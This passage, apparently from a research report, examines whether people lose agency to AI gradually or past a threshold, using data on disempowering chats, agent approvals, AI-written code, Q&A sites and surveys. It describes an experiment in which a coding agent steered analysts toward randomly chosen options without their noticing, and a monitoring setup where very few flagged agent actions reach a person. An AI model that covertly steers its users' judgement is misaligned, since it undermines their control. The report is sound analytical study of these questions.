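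A rate per conversation does not show how many people are affected. If every conversation had the same 0.076% risk of being a severe case, someone who had five conversations a day would have a 75% chance of at least one severe case within a year. If all users were equally active and the same 1% of them had all the severe cases, 7.6% of those users' conversations would be severe. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they can't tell these situations apart. The AI's ratings are also approximate. Over 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

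This definition of disempowerment leaves out much of what agency means in this report. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The rate of disempowerment could therefore be low even if people had lost much of their ability to manage without AI.

The trend analysis used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. The rise took several months, so the release of new models in May can't fully explain it. It also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain it either. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about the AI's mistakes. If better models eliminate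 the mistakes, those complaints disappear and the worrying share rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same.

People rated these conversations more favourably than average, except where they showed regret about what they had done. AI trained on such ratings might learn to encourage deference, which would lead to more of these conversations and more high ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this feedback loop, a program that scores answers during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to invite deference, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers changed the share of disempowering answers very little. The program did not discourage deference, but it seems to contribute little to the loop.

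### What fewer approvals mean

Delegation in ordinary conversations has not risen continuously. In 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Collaborative use then held steady, at 52% of conversations in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

There is more evidence of a trend among users of agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each action unless the user turned this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions rose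 too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.)

Fewer approvals can mean better-targeted supervision, if users who once approved harmless commands one by one now let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the figures this way. Fewer approvals can also mean less supervision, even though interruptions per turn rose, because experienced users may have longer turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt set off about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. If new and experienced users of the agent differ by as much, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133.

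The figures also do not prove that individual users change their habits. Suppose 20% of new users always let the agent run freely and the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to keep using the agent for 750 sessions, it will make up about 40% of experienced users, even though nobody has changed their habits.

An approval may also involve very little supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate could be sensible, since most commands are safe. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, who each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had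 less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check. Even so, a person who stops approving actions individually after a long session may be giving up less control than one would infer from the log, because they had already stopped paying attention.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started with the automated check unless the user chose otherwise. This probably produced a sharp fall in manual approvals. Such a fall would not be evidence of a threshold in people's behaviour, because the company changed a default setting and users can change it back with a keystroke.

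Besides approvals, control can be measured by who makes the decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions and 4% of novices' ended in success that the record could confirm. If people lose their expertise, they may still decide what to do but become less able to recover when the work goes wrong.

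It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which 50 experienced data analysts worked with Claude Code on a fictional farm-advice programme. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the agent argued for one option picked at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without the agent's influence. When they had already stated a preference and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Yet 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire said the recommendation reflected mostly their own judgement. A log that attributed these choices to the analysts would likewise understate the agent's influence.

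The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it did not. The group was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's software before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* reports that Anthropic's finance chief has put the share at over 90%. It also reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and then 75%, and that Microsoft's chief executive has put the share at 20 to 30% in some projects. Thubron warns that these figures are not always comparable, because some count new code and others count all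 code that people wrote with AI's help.

People may get as much practice as before even when their share of the work falls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If so, the fifth or less that they still wrote themselves could have been up to 1.6 times their earlier output. If they wrote 10%, it would have been 0.8 times. Lines of code are a crude measure of practice, but a better one than the human share alone.

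Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

Steady progress can look this sudden when it is measured against a cut-off on a scale. If tasks vary around an average level of automation with a standard deviation of half a level, a rise of 0.84 of a level in the average can take the share of tasks above the cut-off from 1% to 26%. A second rise of the same size then takes it to 85%. Anthropic would need to publish the whole distribution of levels for each month to show whether progress itself had accelerated.

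People directly supervise very little of what these agents do. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked each action and flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. About 50 of those records reached a person, so human supervision there depends heavily on whether the software selects the right ones.

### Questions and edits on public websites

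*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) examines how activity changed on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It compares Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early version was less useful. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Both beginners and experienced users posted less.

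In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found a similar decline on Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's forums for programmers. They suggest that stronger social ties on Reddit kept people there even when AI could answer their questions.

The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Neal Reeves and colleagues, 2024) compared language editions and found little sign of an effect on editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared individual articles and found that editing and readership of new, popular articles fell more if ChatGPT could produce similar text. An average for the whole site can hide such a decline. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that visits by people had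 fallen by about 8% in a year. This could later mean fewer editors, since editors usually start as readers.

These studies measure how much people add to shared knowledge, whereas the models of knowledge collapse concern how much remains. Stack Overflow's old answers are still online, and many are still correct. The decline in contributions there also followed a sudden change in the tools available, so its speed is not evidence of a tipping level.

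### What experts and the public expect

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether designers of AI systems in 2035 would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" that mattered to their lives. Janna Anderson and Lee Rainie reported in *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) that 56% of the 540 who answered said no. This result is now mainly of historical interest, since the experts answered before ChatGPT existed and were not a random sample. The yes-or-no answers also don't show whether the experts expected people to lose control gradually or all at once.

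Surveys of AI researchers ask about permanence more directly. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. In one group, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. In another group, the median estimate that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI was 10%. The second outcome is a case of the first and can't be more likely, so the answers depend heavily on the wording. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and neither asks how the loss would unfold.

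In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, 61% said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% in August 2024. People may want more control because they have lost some, or because they now notice AI in more places. In the same survey, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better.

People who use AI heavily tend to be more positive. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of how they used it. Of these users, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who most often delegated whole tasks were about as likely to say so as the others. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by researchers at Google and elsewhere, examined 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently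 associated long-term use with gains in their own agency, which often mattered more to them than doubts about accuracy.

These people may well be right that they can do more with AI than without it. But both studies left out people who rarely used AI, including any who had stopped because they disliked what it did to them. The answers also don't show what users can do without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode while people report learning more, and the data analysts show how easily people can misjudge an AI's influence on them.

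A 2026 workplace survey addressed dependence more directly. It covered 299 employees of British organisations that had formally introduced AI, with four questions on matters such as deferring to AI's answers and finding it hard to do tasks alone. Daily users reported the strongest signs of dependence. But the survey included each person only once and didn't test their work, so it can't show whether frequent use caused the difficulty or people who already found the tasks hard used AI more.

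### Telling a steady trend from a threshold

Usage logs don't show whether people could stop delegating tasks to AI. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, an AI web browser, and notes that such records can't show why people delegated a task or which tasks they would refuse to hand over. The records would look much the same for someone who delegates every email to save ten minutes and someone who can no longer write one.

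Interruptions in service can help separate these cases. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The programmers might have quickly adjusted to working without ChatGPT, but the use of tools for getting round the block also rose, so some had probably just regained access. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so people had little time to forget how to work without it.

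Measuring the same people repeatedly would be more informative. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of blind people using a navigation robot, notes that early behaviour often differs from later habits, so short trials can mislead. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed chatbot users over several sessions and found that they came to see the chatbot as more competent, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The study suggests that future research use a "cross-lagged" design, which tests whether a change in one thing predicts a later change in another.

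Applied to skill, this design would need regular tests without AI as well as usage records. Let s be how far a person's unaided score is above its usual level, and let p be how far their delegation is above its usual level. The simplest version is:

s(next) = as − bp

p(next) = cp − ds

Here a and c are the shares of each departure that last until the next test, b is the harm that delegation does to skill, and d is the extra delegation that follows a loss of skill. When a and c are below 1, a small departure grows by itself only if bd is greater than (1 − a)(1 − c). For example, if a is 0.9 and c is 0.8, then (1 − a)(1 − c) is 0.02, so the departure fades when b and d are both 0.1 (bd = 0.01) and grows when both are 0.2 (bd = 0.04).

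In a steady decline, the product would stay well below the limit even as skill fell. If the product rose towards the limit as more people delegated, a threshold might be near. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes tracking how much work people cede to AI as a first step in slowing disempowerment. Those records would provide p but not s, so researchers could not estimate b or d from them. Even if both p and s were recorded, a busy season could raise delegation and lower test scores at the same time, which would make b look larger than it is. Randomly assigning people to work without AI in some weeks would reduce this problem.

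Testing for hysteresis requires changing something that influences delegation and then changing it back. Fixing the share of work people delegate would not suffice, because the models of skill loss have only one stable level of skill when a rule fixes that share. A company could make an AI tool free for six months, restore the old price, and measure delegation and unaided skill throughout. If people still delegated more and performed worse alone a month later than they did before the free period, they might be stuck or might simply need longer to relearn. The company would have to keep measuring at the old price to see whether delegation and skill returned to their earlier levels or settled at new ones.
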